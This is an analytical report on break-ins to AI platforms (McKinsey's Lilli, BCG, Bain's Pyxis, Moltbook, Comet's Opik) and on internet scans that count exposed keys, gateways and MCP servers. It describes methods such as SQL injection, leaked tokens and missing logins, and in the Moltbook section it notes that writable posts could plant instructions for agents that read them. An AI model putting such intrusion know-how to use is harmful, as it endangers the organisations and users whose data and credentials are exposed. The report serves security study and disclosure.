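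None of the three scopes lets an application access email, documents or calendars, or change another person's profile. The post says that the token's scopes "included" these three, so there may have been others, and other users' tokens may have had different ones. The demonstrated damage outside the assistant was therefore to employees' privacy, and the most likely next step was phishing. The damage inside the assistant was much greater, because the conversations and uploaded files could contain anything people had chosen to share.

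*50,000+ Azure AD Users Exposed via Unsecured API*, a report by another security company, CloudSEK, describes a shorter route to the same permission scope, one that required no debug page or stolen password. (Azure AD is the former name of Entra ID.) An endpoint whose address was in a JavaScript file issued Graph tokens with `User.Read.All` to anyone who requested one, which exposed data on more than 50,000 users. CloudSEK found the flaw with its own scanning product, so this report also comes from a vendor that sells a way to find the problem it describes.

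### Comparing the account with Django's code

Because the company is unnamed, the best independent check on the first half of the story is Django's public source code. The code supports the main claim, that a stranger could read the administrator's password on a debug page, but is less consistent with some of the details.

One of these is the list of endpoints. Django's *debug.py* includes the application's list of addresses in the debug page for an address that does not exist, not in the one for a server error. The researchers seem to attribute everything to a single malformed request. They may have loaded both pages and described them as one, or the list may have been among the local variables in the stack trace. The difference hardly matters for security, because the same setting turns on both pages, but it suggests that the post simplifies what happened.

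The system prompt could have reached the page in several ways. If it was a local variable, it must have been within Django's 4,096-character limit, since the researchers say they saw the full text. Settings have no such limit, so a longer prompt could have appeared there.

The password was probably visible because the name `ADMIN_USER_PWD` contains none of the filter's terms. Both old and new versions of Django would have shown it. This is an inference from the code, since Rehme and colleagues do not mention the filter or the Django version.

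The researchers do not mention finding an API key for a model provider either, though an assistant's environment might well contain one. The filter may have masked it, the assistant may have authenticated to its model another way, or the researchers may have left the key out of their post.

The type of server is the least certain point. The researchers write that Django's debug page shows all environment variables available to the process. What the page shows depends on the server, and their description fits runserver, Django's development server, better than the usual production servers. In Moose (2022), *META data differs between development runserver and Apache*, a developer found that two environment variables he relied on were present in the request data under runserver but missing under Apache, a common production web server.

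If the researchers' description is exact, the company had probably put runserver on the public internet, though this is another inference because the post does not name the server. The source file for runserver, *basehttp.py*, contains a warning that nobody has reviewed the server for security issues, followed by "DON'T USE IT FOR PRODUCTION USE!"

Another plausible reading is that the developers loaded the administrator's name and password from the environment into Django's settings, under the same names, and the researchers called these settings environment variables. In that case the page would have looked much the same on any server. This reading requires only one mistake by the company, leaving debug mode on, while the other requires two. However, it does not fit the researchers' statement that the page showed every environment variable.

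## Other reported break-ins to AI platforms

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* disclosed the break-in that prompted SRLabs' research on March 9, 2026. CodeWall, a startup that sells security testing by an AI agent, had directed its agent at Lilli, the assistant McKinsey built for its staff. Over the next five weeks, CodeWall published similar reports on McKinsey's two main rivals, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain. Other researchers had by then found an open database behind Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. In October, an intruder stole keys from the company behind Opik, a platform for testing and monitoring agents. As far as the reports show, none of these five cases required tricking a model.

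### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli answers McKinsey consultants' questions from the firm's own research and analyzes documents for them. The testing agent started with McKinsey's domain name and no login. It found the documentation for Lilli's API, the set of endpoints through which programs use the backend. Many frameworks generate such documentation automatically, but McKinsey had left it open to the public. It covered more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login.

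One of the 22 wrote users' search queries to the database, and it was vulnerable to SQL injection. Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. A backend usually has a command written in advance, with gaps for the user's input. If it pastes that input directly into a gap, the database receives a single string and cannot separate the developer's words from the user's. A visitor can then enter SQL that changes the command, for example to make it return other people's records. The standard defense is to send the command and the user's values separately, so that the database treats the values only as data.

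Lilli's developers had used the standard defense for values, which is to send them to the database separately from the command. But the requests were in JSON, a text format that gives each value a field name, and the backend pasted those names straight into the command. The standard defense does not cover column names, because a database does not accept them separately. If a request can determine which columns a command uses, the backend should compare each name with a fixed list and reject any that is not on it. Developers can easily forget this check, since field names normally come from the company's own front end and users never type them. However, anyone who sends requests without the front end can choose any name.

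The agent discovered the flaw because the database's error messages repeated the field names it had sent. According to CodeWall, the errors revealed more of the command's structure over 15 attempts, until the database returned live data. The debug page in the SRLabs case similarly gave a stranger details meant for developers. The injection would still have been possible with a generic error message, but probably much slower.

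CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the break-in took two hours and $20 of model use. By then the agent could read and change the whole production database. CodeWall says it held 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the research documents that Lilli searches. The agent also found an insecure direct object reference, a flaw in which the backend returns a record without checking whether the requester is allowed to see it. Combined with the injection, this flaw let the agent read individual employees' search histories. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an intruder could have rewritten them too.

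McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the flaw within hours. It also said that it had investigated with help from outside forensics experts and found "no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorized person had seen clients' data or confidential information.

This seems to contradict CodeWall's account, since consultants discuss clients in their chats. But the agent could have counted the messages without reading them. The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026) considers the vulnerability credible and the scope unproven. It objects that CodeWall's post doesn't distinguish between data an intruder could reach, data the intruder read and data the intruder copied. It also notes that the post gives no evidence of whether the large figures are row counts or records the agent retrieved. CodeWall says it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm the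 flaws.

Both companies may therefore be right, but McKinsey's statement covers only client information, not employees' data. CodeWall reports that the agent saw a real employee identifier in the results. A finding of "no evidence" also depends on what the logs recorded and how far back they went. Price says McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

The totals are at least plausible. CodeWall says Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month. If each prompt and each answer counts as a message, two and a half years at that rate would produce at least 30 million messages. The 57,000 accounts exceed McKinsey's roughly 43,000 employees, but former employees could explain the difference. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, although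 it may have been more concerned with what else the post revealed.

The commentary also questions the two-hour timeline, because blind injection, in which the attacker infers the data from indirect signs, is normally slow, though detailed error messages could have sped it up. Two hours seems believable for gaining access to the database, but much less so for copying tens of millions of messages. CodeWall's claim that a changed system prompt "leaves no log trail" is weaker, since any company that logs changes to its database would have a record.

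CodeWall found the flaw on February 28 and reported it on March 1. The next day McKinsey blocked unauthenticated access to the 22 endpoints, removed public access to the documentation and took a development environment offline. Price believes McKinsey's public disclosure policy, which invites researchers to report flaws, permitted the test. According to the commentary, however, nobody has confirmed whether the policy covered Lilli's production database.

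Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports company Dream11, described the flaws to The Stack as "Classic AppSec [application security] failures that just happened to reach an AI system." That description fits every step of the break-in. Because the target was an AI system, the database contained both the staff's conversations and the assistant's instructions.

### BCG's data warehouse and Bain's Pyxis

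The BCG system was chiefly a data warehouse, a large database for analysis. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that the system's documentation was also public and listed 372 endpoints. One of them ran any SQL command a visitor sent and required no login. BCG had built it for analysts to send SQL, so the agent did not need an injection. The endpoint gave read and write access to 3.17 trillion rows, including licensed data on people's jobs and pay. CodeWall discovered the flaw and notified BCG on March 12. BCG received the full evidence on March 14 and closed the endpoint that day. It gave feedback on drafts of the post but declined to comment publicly.

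Bain's Pyxis is closer to an AI agent. Part of Bain's private equity practice uses it to assess companies, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*, a short summary of a news report. Its chatbot helps users analyze billions of consumer purchases.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* describes how an agent found a username and password in the site's JavaScript bundle and logged in within 18 minutes. The credentials seemed to belong to a service account, which a program uses instead of a person. CodeWall guesses that a developer put the credentials in a configuration file, which the build tool then packed into the front end.

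The pages this account could open showed little of interest. But one endpoint accepted SQL and returned the results in error messages, and its database account could read and change 11 databases. CodeWall does not say whether an ordinary client's login would have worked on that endpoint. If it would have, changing the leaked password blocked outsiders but still left clients able to read each other's data.

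The databases contained 159 billion rows of purchase records with pseudonymous customer numbers, which any market research platform might hold. They also contained 9,989 conversations that existed only because Bain had added a chatbot. Clients' employees had asked the chatbot about their competitors, in one case how many customers one company had lost to another. A rival could learn from such a question what a company was worried about, even without seeing the answer.

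The agent also found 36,869 login tokens in the activity log, each next to an employee's email address. They were JSON Web Tokens, which are signed and contain the holder's identity and an expiry date. A backend usually checks only the signature and the date, so its operators cannot easily cancel a single token early. Pyxis tokens lasted 365 days, far longer than the Microsoft tokens in the SRLabs case, so an intruder could have used tokens from a months-old copy of the log. An activity log has to record who did what, but it can do so without storing working credentials.

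CodeWall says the tokens would have let an attacker impersonate any Bain employee on the platform. However, the figure is the number of tokens, and one person can receive many. CodeWall does not report how many were still valid or whether it tried any.

Another endpoint could create accounts and change entries in Okta, the service that manages logins. An intruder who created an account this way could have kept access after Bain changed the leaked password. CodeWall describes this as a possibility and does not report creating an account.

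CodeWall's agent began examining Bain's systems on March 12, but CodeWall did not write to Bain until March 17. Bain published a new bundle and changed the password on March 18, and finished the repairs on March 19. CodeWall calls the response quick and professional but does not say whether Bain canceled the tokens in the log. Its post quotes no statement from Bain, so it gives only CodeWall's account of how much was exposed. OODA Loop attributes its figures to CodeWall and does not independently confirm them.

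### Moltbook

Moltbook lets AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that he had not written any of its code and had left that to an AI model. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers found the address and publishable key of the site's Supabase database within minutes of looking through its JavaScript files in January 2026. The key was supposed to be public, but Moltbook had not turned on row-level security, so anyone with the key could read and change every table.

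The researchers used error messages to find more of the database. When they asked for a table that did not exist, the error message suggested the name of one that did. They counted about 4.75 million records.

About 1.5 million of these were agents' accounts, each with its Moltbook token. Anyone with a token could post and send messages as that agent. The token alone would not have given control of the agent, which ran elsewhere with its own model and tools. Far fewer people than agents were affected, because only about 17,000 owners had registered all the agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz counts 35,000 exposed email addresses, some from a waiting list for a new product.

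The private messages may have been more damaging. The database held 4,060 conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI API keys in plain text. Kenney and colleagues warn that keys can spread into an agent's conversation history. In this case, the keys had reached another company's database, where their owners' own security measures could not protect them.

The repair took several rounds. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31, and Moltbook secured the tables with agents and owners by 23:29, then the private messages and some other tables at 00:13. At 00:31 the researchers found that they could still change posts and confirmed it by editing one. Moltbook had started with the tables that contained secrets. The posts were already public, but without row-level security strangers could also rewrite them. Because agents read these posts, an intruder could have used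 this conventional flaw for a model-level attack by planting instructions in them.

Moltbook blocked editing 13 minutes after the researchers discovered it was possible. The researchers then found more open tables, including the waiting list, and Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00, just under three hours after the first report. Moltbook thanked the researchers, who say they deleted the data they had accessed. The order of the fixes shows that an owner can stop the reported leak and still leave the database open to changes.

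Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* repeats Wiz's findings and adds no test of its own. Better support comes from Wiz's acknowledgment that Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, independently found the same misconfiguration. This makes the flaw hard to doubt. Because both found it so quickly, it is also more likely that others did too and did not report it. Wiz does not say whether anyone checked for earlier access.

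### Comet's Opik

Opik stores its users' API keys for model providers so that one model can grade another's answers. In October 2026, an intruder gained access to Opik. Comet, which makes Opik, contained the incident on October 26 and published *Opik Security Incident: October 2026* the next day. The notice begins "No customer data, accounts, or API keys were accessed." This refers only to customers' API keys, as the intruder did get keys that belonged to Comet.

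*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes Comet's disclosure in detail. Between October 24 and 26, the intruder used an API key from an inactive account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces. The account had no administrator rights, but a flaw in the settings for model providers let the intruder obtain 29 of the keys that Comet used for OpenAI and Anthropic. Comet says it has no evidence that its own systems leaked the inactive account's key.

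Comet has not explained exactly how the intruder extracted the 29 keys, but its fixes suggest that the intruder may have made Opik send them to another server. Opik hides a saved key on the screen but sends it to the provider's address with each request. If a user could change that address without re-entering the key, Opik would send the key to the new address, which could be the user's own server. Comet now requires users to re-enter the key whenever they change the address, and it restricts which addresses Opik can contact.

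GitLab's *CVE-2026-67425* (2026) describes a closely related flaw in another program, Flyto2 Core, which read the operator's key from an environment variable and sent it to whatever address the caller supplied. The program checked the address only to prevent server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send requests to internal systems that the outsider cannot reach directly. The check allowed any public address, including an attacker's, so the key could leak without any page displaying it.

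Comet learned of the break-in from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. Comet revoked the stolen keys, removed the inactive account from every workspace and looked for other inactive accounts. It says customers were unaffected, based on access logs that include those for accounts the intruder had created. According to Brinsa, Comet does not say whether the inactive account had permission to change provider settings or whether the intruder used one of the new accounts.

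Comet also says the incident did not affect copies of Opik that customers run themselves. But earlier open-source versions contained the flaw, and a standard installation has no login, so anyone who can reach its API can change the provider settings. Brinsa points out that updating adds the rule about re-entering the key, while standard installations still relax the restriction on addresses. That default helps companies whose models run on their internal network, but it is safe only if strangers cannot reach Opik.

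Similar products have had trouble protecting the keys they store. Langfuse's *Responsible Disclosure* credits researchers with finding that ordinary members of a project could retrieve its saved provider keys. According to VulnCheck's *helicone cross tenant provider key disclosure via missing organization filter*, an administrator of one organization in Helicone could get another organization's decrypted keys because the endpoint did not check which organization a key belonged to. Neither report describes a theft. SecurityWeek reports that a security incident at Braintrust, another evaluation platform, affected at least one customer, that three others saw suspicious jumps in their use of AI providers, and that Braintrust advised customers to replace their stored keys.

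### Which flaws recur

The table compares the five cases with the SRLabs case. "Not reported" means the published accounts do not mention the item, though it may have been present.

| Case | First way in | Data open without a login? | Helpful error messages? | Credentials within reach | Could an intruder change data or settings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRLabs' unnamed company | Administrator's password on a debug page | No | Yes | Employees' OAuth tokens | Yes |
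| McKinsey's Lilli | Endpoint without a login, then SQL injection | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| BCG's data warehouse | Endpoint that ran SQL without a login | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Bain's Pyxis | Password in the bundle | No | Yes | 36,869 login tokens | Yes |
| Moltbook | Database without row-level security | Yes | Yes | 1.5 million agent tokens and some OpenAI keys | Yes |
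| Comet's Opik | API key of an inactive account | No | Not reported | 29 provider keys | Yes, apparently |

The intruders got in differently from case to case, but what they could do once inside was more similar. In four of the six cases they could take more credentials, and in nearly all of them they could make changes. Requiring a login would have kept strangers out of three of the systems. In the other three, the intruder had a valid credential, so the backend's login check worked as designed.

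### Why case reports give no rate

Six cases chosen for their results cannot show how common such flaws are. Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organizations with public disclosure policies, and it suggested McKinsey. CodeWall then chose BCG and Bain because they resembled McKinsey. CodeWall calls the outcome "Three for Three" but does not say how many other organizations its agent tested without success. The three firms also compete and built similar products at about the same time, so they may share mistakes that a hospital or a bank would not make. Moltbook attracted researchers because it had suddenly become famous.

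CodeWall, Wiz and SRLabs all sell security products or services, which is a reason to doubt the largest totals and the claims that ordinary testing would have failed. In its post about Bain, CodeWall concedes that any scanner could have flagged the password in the bundle, but later argues that traditional tests are inadequate. There is less reason to doubt that the flaws existed, because McKinsey confirmed its own, BCG reviewed the report on its system and a second researcher found Moltbook's. As owners of the affected systems, McKinsey and Comet also had good reason to describe their losses narrowly, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs they relied on.

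Case reports also leave out most failed attacks and most problems that the owner doesn't notice. In all six cases, someone outside the company discovered the problem or raised the alarm. If nobody does, there is no case to report. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published a rare report that includes an unsuccessful attack. In May 2026, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident, but they failed. The report also covers a theft that March, when attackers stole one of METR's API keys and used a substantial amount of its credit with a model provider. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

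A post like CodeWall's would never have mentioned an exposed endpoint that yielded nothing, but a rate has to include such endpoints. To calculate a rate, researchers need to choose a set of deployments before they know the results, test them all the same way and count the sound ones too.

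## How common the flaws are: crawls and internet-wide scans

Researchers have tried two methods of measuring how common these flaws are. In a crawl, they load many websites as a browser would and search everything the sites send back for credentials. In an internet-wide scan, they look for servers that run a particular program and check which ones accept requests from anyone. The crawl described here measures leaked keys, and the scans mostly measure missing logins.

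### Working keys on ordinary websites

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about 9.3 million domains for credentials. They used the September 2025 edition of the HTTP Archive, a collection of recorded page loads from the sites that Chrome users visit most. Each recording contains every file the browser received, including scripts loaded by other scripts.

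The researchers ran a tool that recognizes credentials by their format, and it reported 557 types. From these they chose 14 services whose keys could do serious damage, including Amazon's cloud, GitHub, Stripe, Slack and OpenAI. The tool had flagged about two million candidate keys for these services. The researchers tested them by sending the providers harmless requests, such as one that returns only an account identifier. The providers accepted 1,748 of the keys, or 0.09%.

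Most of the false alarms were strings mistaken for GitHub tokens, because the tool flagged any 40 hexadecimal characters as a possible token. Other formats are more distinctive. Of 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, 181 worked, and the researchers attribute the failures mainly to keys that the owners had already revoked or replaced. Counting the OpenAI keys without testing them would have given nearly six times the number of working keys.

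The 1,748 valid keys appeared on 9,804 websites, or about one site in a thousand. That total adds the counts for the 14 services, so a site that leaked keys for two services is counted twice. It also overstates the number of careless site owners, because 3,752 cases come from a single key that one outside company put into a script many sites loaded.

The 181 OpenAI keys were on 256 sites. OpenAI was the only specialist model provider among the 14 services, so a leaked Anthropic key, for example, would not have counted. The crawl also covered only landing pages and did not log in anywhere. Demir and colleagues therefore reasonably call their totals a lower bound. But the figure is weak evidence of how common leaked keys are in agent deployments, because nobody knows how many of the 9.3 million domains use OpenAI, or how many of the 256 sites used their key to run an agent.

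The crawl gives better evidence of how much access a leaked key can provide. The 119 valid GitHub tokens gave write access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token alone gave access to 3,496 repositories. A public JavaScript file also contained the Amazon keys of a bank that regulators consider important to the world's financial system. Those keys gave full access to several services, including the one where the bank stored other secrets.

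### Why scanning source code misses most of them

JavaScript files contained 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundles made by common build tools. When a build tool copies an environment variable's value into a bundle, the repository still contains only the variable's name, so scanning the repository doesn't reveal the exposure.

About 16% of the exposed credentials came from third-party resources, so scanning a site's own repository would miss them. The share was highest for OpenAI keys, at 24%. Scanning the public page without running it would find few cases, since only 478, about 5%, were in the first HTML file the server sent.

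Demir and colleagues conclude that scanning source code and other static files, as earlier studies did, is fundamentally insufficient for the web. Their evidence is good but indirect, because they did not have the sites' source code. A key typed directly into front-end code also ends up in the bundle, and a repository scan would have caught it. Of the 40 owners who told the researchers what had gone wrong, eight described a bundling problem, one of the most common answers, while others described ordinary coding errors, such as a key left over from a test. The share of keys that were in bundles but not in the source therefore remains unknown, though scanning the finished bundle would catch a key in either case.

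Even that scan has limits. About a third of the exposed credentials were in a simple encoding that the researchers' tool could reverse. One developer told the researchers that his company's code scrambled its keys so that scanning tools wouldn't flag them, though anyone who read the script could presumably still recover them.

### Half removed, a quarter revoked

The researchers looked for the same keys in nine archived crawls, going back as far as five years, and found that the keys had been public for roughly 12 months on average. A single crawl is more likely to catch a key that stays online for years than one that the owner removes within a week, which raises the average. But every key in the sample was still exposed, so the average leaves out any later exposure, which lowers it. OpenAI keys had been public for less time, partly because few people had one before late 2022.

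Demir and colleagues then tried to warn the owners. They sent 9,746 emails, 58% of which bounced, and reached the owners of 1,727 websites. They checked daily for two weeks, and again after about six months, whether each key was still on the page and whether the provider still accepted it.

| | Before the emails | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
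| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The two rows have different starting totals, probably because three providers blocked the researchers' checks. After 14 days, owners had removed about half of the keys from their pages but revoked only about 26%. OpenAI keys disappeared from websites fastest, falling by 71%, but OpenAI was also one of the services whose keys many owners removed without revoking.

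The study had no control group of owners who received no email. But without a warning, only about 10% of keys had disappeared in the first month, so the emails very likely made a difference.

By day 172, more keys were back on the websites. The researchers think owners had exposed them again by accident, which could happen if a team fixes the published bundle but not the build settings that put the key there. Some keys may also have only seemed to be gone on day 14 because pages failed to load properly. The number of working keys kept falling, but more than half of those that worked at the start still worked six months after the warning.

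If an owner removes an exposed key without revoking it, every saved copy still works, and the researchers traced old exposures through a web archive. Owners may hesitate to revoke a key that another part of their business also uses, because that part would stop working until someone replaced the key there. Some told the researchers that their keys were safe to publish because they were public or read-only, but several of these owners had not known that their keys allowed more than that.

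Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May 2026 the company behind the AI gateway LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories, then distributed a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. Users downloaded that version about 49,000 times.

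### Gateways that accept the example key

LiteLLM's customers can expose their gateways more simply, by keeping the example master key from the setup guide. A comment in the guide tells them to replace it with a long random value before real use. Whoever has the master key controls the gateway and the provider keys stored there.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan in which the security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet in February 2026. Of these, 294 (9.6%) accepted the example key. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), 191 of the 294 required no authentication, so they would have accepted any key. The operators of the other 103 (3.4% of all the gateways found) had apparently set up a master key and left it at the example value.

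The larger group existed because, before version 1.82.0, a LiteLLM gateway that started without a master key gave every visitor administrator rights. The gateway otherwise worked normally, with no sign of a problem. LiteLLM's security policy does not count such setup mistakes by operators as vulnerabilities in the software. Django's developers made much the same argument about debug pages.

Wiz confirmed that an administrator's credential worked on these gateways, which is more than most scans establish. Shriki does not report how many of the 294 held a provider's key, and some may have been abandoned experiments. The 9.6% also excludes a separate bug in LiteLLM's handling of MCP connections, which let strangers without a valid key enter hundreds of gateways and reach some of their connected tools.

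When Wiz scanned again in August, it found more than 85,000 apparent gateways. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that most of these seem to be honeypots or test systems, so Wiz does not compare the two counts. Any honeypots among the 3,074 from February probably made that scan's percentage too high, because a honeypot is meant to let attackers in and would therefore tend to accept the example key.

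### MCP servers: 40% or 15%

Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of remote MCP servers had no authentication. They started with 28,715 addresses from two search engines that index servers, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server, so the count is fairly reliable.

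A server counted as unauthenticated if it offered its tools to anyone, no matter what the tools did. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations and did not seem to hold sensitive data. One, however, let anyone query a company's customer database that was meant for internal use, with more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. The paper does not give the sample size, so readers cannot estimate how many of the 3,233 open servers are similar to that one.

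In May 2026, Microsoft reported that 15% of remote MCP servers were severely insecure, meaning that they gave strangers access to sensitive internal data or to functions that could make changes. The figure comes from Defender for Cloud, a security product. Microsoft does not say how many servers the figure covers or how it decided which data were sensitive.

The two percentages are compatible because they cover different sets of servers. Without the demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues' share would have been much lower, perhaps below Microsoft's. Companies that pay for a security product also differ as a group from everyone who puts an MCP server online, though it is hard to say which way this shifts the result. These companies may configure their servers more carefully, but they probably also connect them to more valuable data.

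Servers that require a login can also have flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Most of these servers had problems with dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register itself with the login service without anyone approving it. The 119 servers were about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study. The researchers could test only servers that allowed this kind of registration and let an outsider complete the login, which excluded those with strict company access rules, so the finding applies to the more open servers.

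### Agent builders that start without a login

Besides the percentage, Microsoft describes three programs for building or running agents. They differ in how many mistakes an operator has to make.

Mage AI, which runs data and AI pipelines, could be exposed without any mistake by the operator. Its official installation package for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of servers, put the application on a public address without a login. Anyone who opened the web page could run commands under an account with nearly full control of those servers. Microsoft found installations like this online, and attackers were already exploiting them. Mage AI has since turned authentication on by default.

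The agents in kagent help operate a Kubernetes system. By default, kagent has no login and is not public. If an operator exposes it without adding a login, a stranger could ask an agent to start a program with high privileges or retrieve the API keys stored for model services. The request goes through the model, but it is not usefully described as a model-level attack, because the agent is doing its normal job for someone who should not have had access to it.

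Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio also has no login by default and is public only if someone makes it so. Microsoft shows one exposed copy that displayed the API keys of connected AI services in plain text. Microsoft does not report how many copies it found of any of the three programs.

The security company Intruder published counts for similar products. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes a survey of about two million hosts, which Intruder chose mainly because their names suggested AI. Flowise and Langflow are tools for building agents, and Open WebUI is a chat interface.

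| Product | Reachable | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise | More than 2,650 | 92 | About 3% |
| Langflow | More than 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Open WebUI | More than 12,000 | 24 | About 0.2% |

Marr's summary would lead readers to expect much higher shares than these. He calls the AI systems in the survey more vulnerable and misconfigured on average than any other software his company has investigated, but gives no comparable figures for other software. In the survey, nearly all public Open WebUI installations required a login.

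Anyone who visited the open Flowise installations could read and change the agents' prompts and workflows. One installation also exposed its list of saved credentials, but not the stored values. Marr points out that an intruder could still extract data from the connected services through the agent's tools, which use those credentials. The survey also found chatbots that exposed their API keys in plain text. Marr does not report testing whether the keys worked, which would have meant using someone else's credentials.

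### 320,102 services, half of them Ollama

The largest count of AI services comes from Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. They searched for 15 products using FOFA, a search engine that indexes servers, and had identified 320,102 public services by April 20, 2025.

This study's total does not show a widespread lack of authentication, although *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) cites the study as evidence of one. The total counts every service that matched a product's usual page title, response or network port, including services with a proper login. It also includes 24,531 installations of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that many people use for work unrelated to language models. Two network addresses accounted for 6,206 of the services, so the total is not a count of separate operators.

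Hou and colleagues tested a random sample of services for each of 13 products to see which answered requests without a login. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, did so in 309 of 384 cases (80%), and Open WebUI did so in 2 of 381.

Weighting each sample by the number of services it represents gives an overall rate of about 43%, but this figure almost entirely reflects how popular Ollama is and how people set it up. Around 94% of the open services in the estimate are copies of Ollama, and excluding Ollama lowers the rate to about 5%.

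An open Ollama server also puts less at risk than an open agent backend. It normally runs a model on the owner's hardware, so it mainly gives strangers free computing. But some servers pass requests on to a paid model. Marr's team counted 518 well-known commercial models behind the open servers in its survey, and in those cases a stranger could run up a bill on someone else's account without seeing the key.

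Hammouchi and Lenzini write that Ollama by default accepts connections only from the same machine, but that the documented way to share it with other users makes it listen on every network connection. This corrects Hou and colleagues, who write that it is publicly accessible by default. Ollama adds no login when shared this way. Its developers assume the operator will provide a firewall, but many operators evidently do not.

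### Counting OpenClaw

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. The owner configures it on a web control panel, which can also show its stored credentials and conversations. When OpenClaw suddenly became popular in January 2026, several security companies tried to count the panels on the public internet.

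| Source | Date | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31 | 21,639 | Panels found by page title |
| Cruz | January 27 to February 8 | More than 30,000 | Distinct installations seen on any day |
| SiliconANGLE | February | 28,663 | Network addresses |
| TechRadar | February | 40,214 | Installations, from the same research |
| *ASTELD* | Late March | More than 500,000 | Installations reported as internet-facing |

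Part of the increase is real growth. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a rise from about 1,000 panels to more than 21,000 in under a week. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, added up Bitsight's daily scans, so the total includes installations that people tried briefly and then deleted. SiliconANGLE (2026) and TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* both report on work by SecurityScorecard, but their figures differ because one address can host several installations. The half million in *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, is a secondhand figure, and the paper does not explain how it was calculated.

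None of these figures counts open panels. Censys found most of the panels it saw still required a token. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 installations as vulnerable to attacks that run an intruder's code, but TechRadar wrote in its headline that hackers had full control of more than 28,000 systems, which is roughly the number of addresses with a reachable panel.

The number of panels that a stranger could use was apparently much smaller. MITRE (2026) reports that a researcher identified hundreds of exposed panels on January 25 and got credentials for various connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) also reports exposed API keys and private chat histories in several cases, but adds that many of the installations were properly secured. Neither source reports how many of the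 hundreds of panels exposed credentials.

These panels were often open because OpenClaw automatically trusted connections from the machine it ran on, which is reasonable for a program on a laptop. Owners who wanted to reach it from elsewhere often put it behind a reverse proxy, a web server that accepts outside requests and passes them on. If the proxy ran on the same machine, every request seemed to come from that machine, and OpenClaw could give a stranger the owner's access.

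The developers removed the option to run without authentication when they renamed the program OpenClaw at the end of January. Cruz found that people were still installing the previous version. The new version accepted a single letter as a password, so a panel that required a password was not necessarily safe.

### Why the percentages do not combine

| Study | Denominator | What counted as exposed | Result | Did anyone confirm a real credential? |
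|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues | 9.3 million domains | A key that its provider accepted | 1,748 keys | Yes, all of them |
| Shriki | 3,074 LiteLLM gateways | Example key worked | 9.6% | Yes, the gateway's own key |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 MCP servers | Tools offered without a login | 40.55% | No |
| Microsoft | Not published | MCP server with open access to sensitive data or functions | 15% | Not for this figure |
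| Hou and colleagues | Samples of 36 to 384 per product | Request answered without a login | 0.3% to 81% | No |
| Marr | 300 to 12,000 installations per agent or chat product | Usable without a login | 0.2% to 8% | Some keys visible, no test reported |
| Censys | None, only a total | Control panel reachable | 21,639 panels | No |

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because the studies do not sample a common population of AI deployments. The denominator is all popular websites in one study and the public copies of a single product in another. None of the scans cover gateways and MCP servers on companies' internal networks, even though Wiz found LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments. One company can also appear several times, with a website, a gateway and an MCP server.

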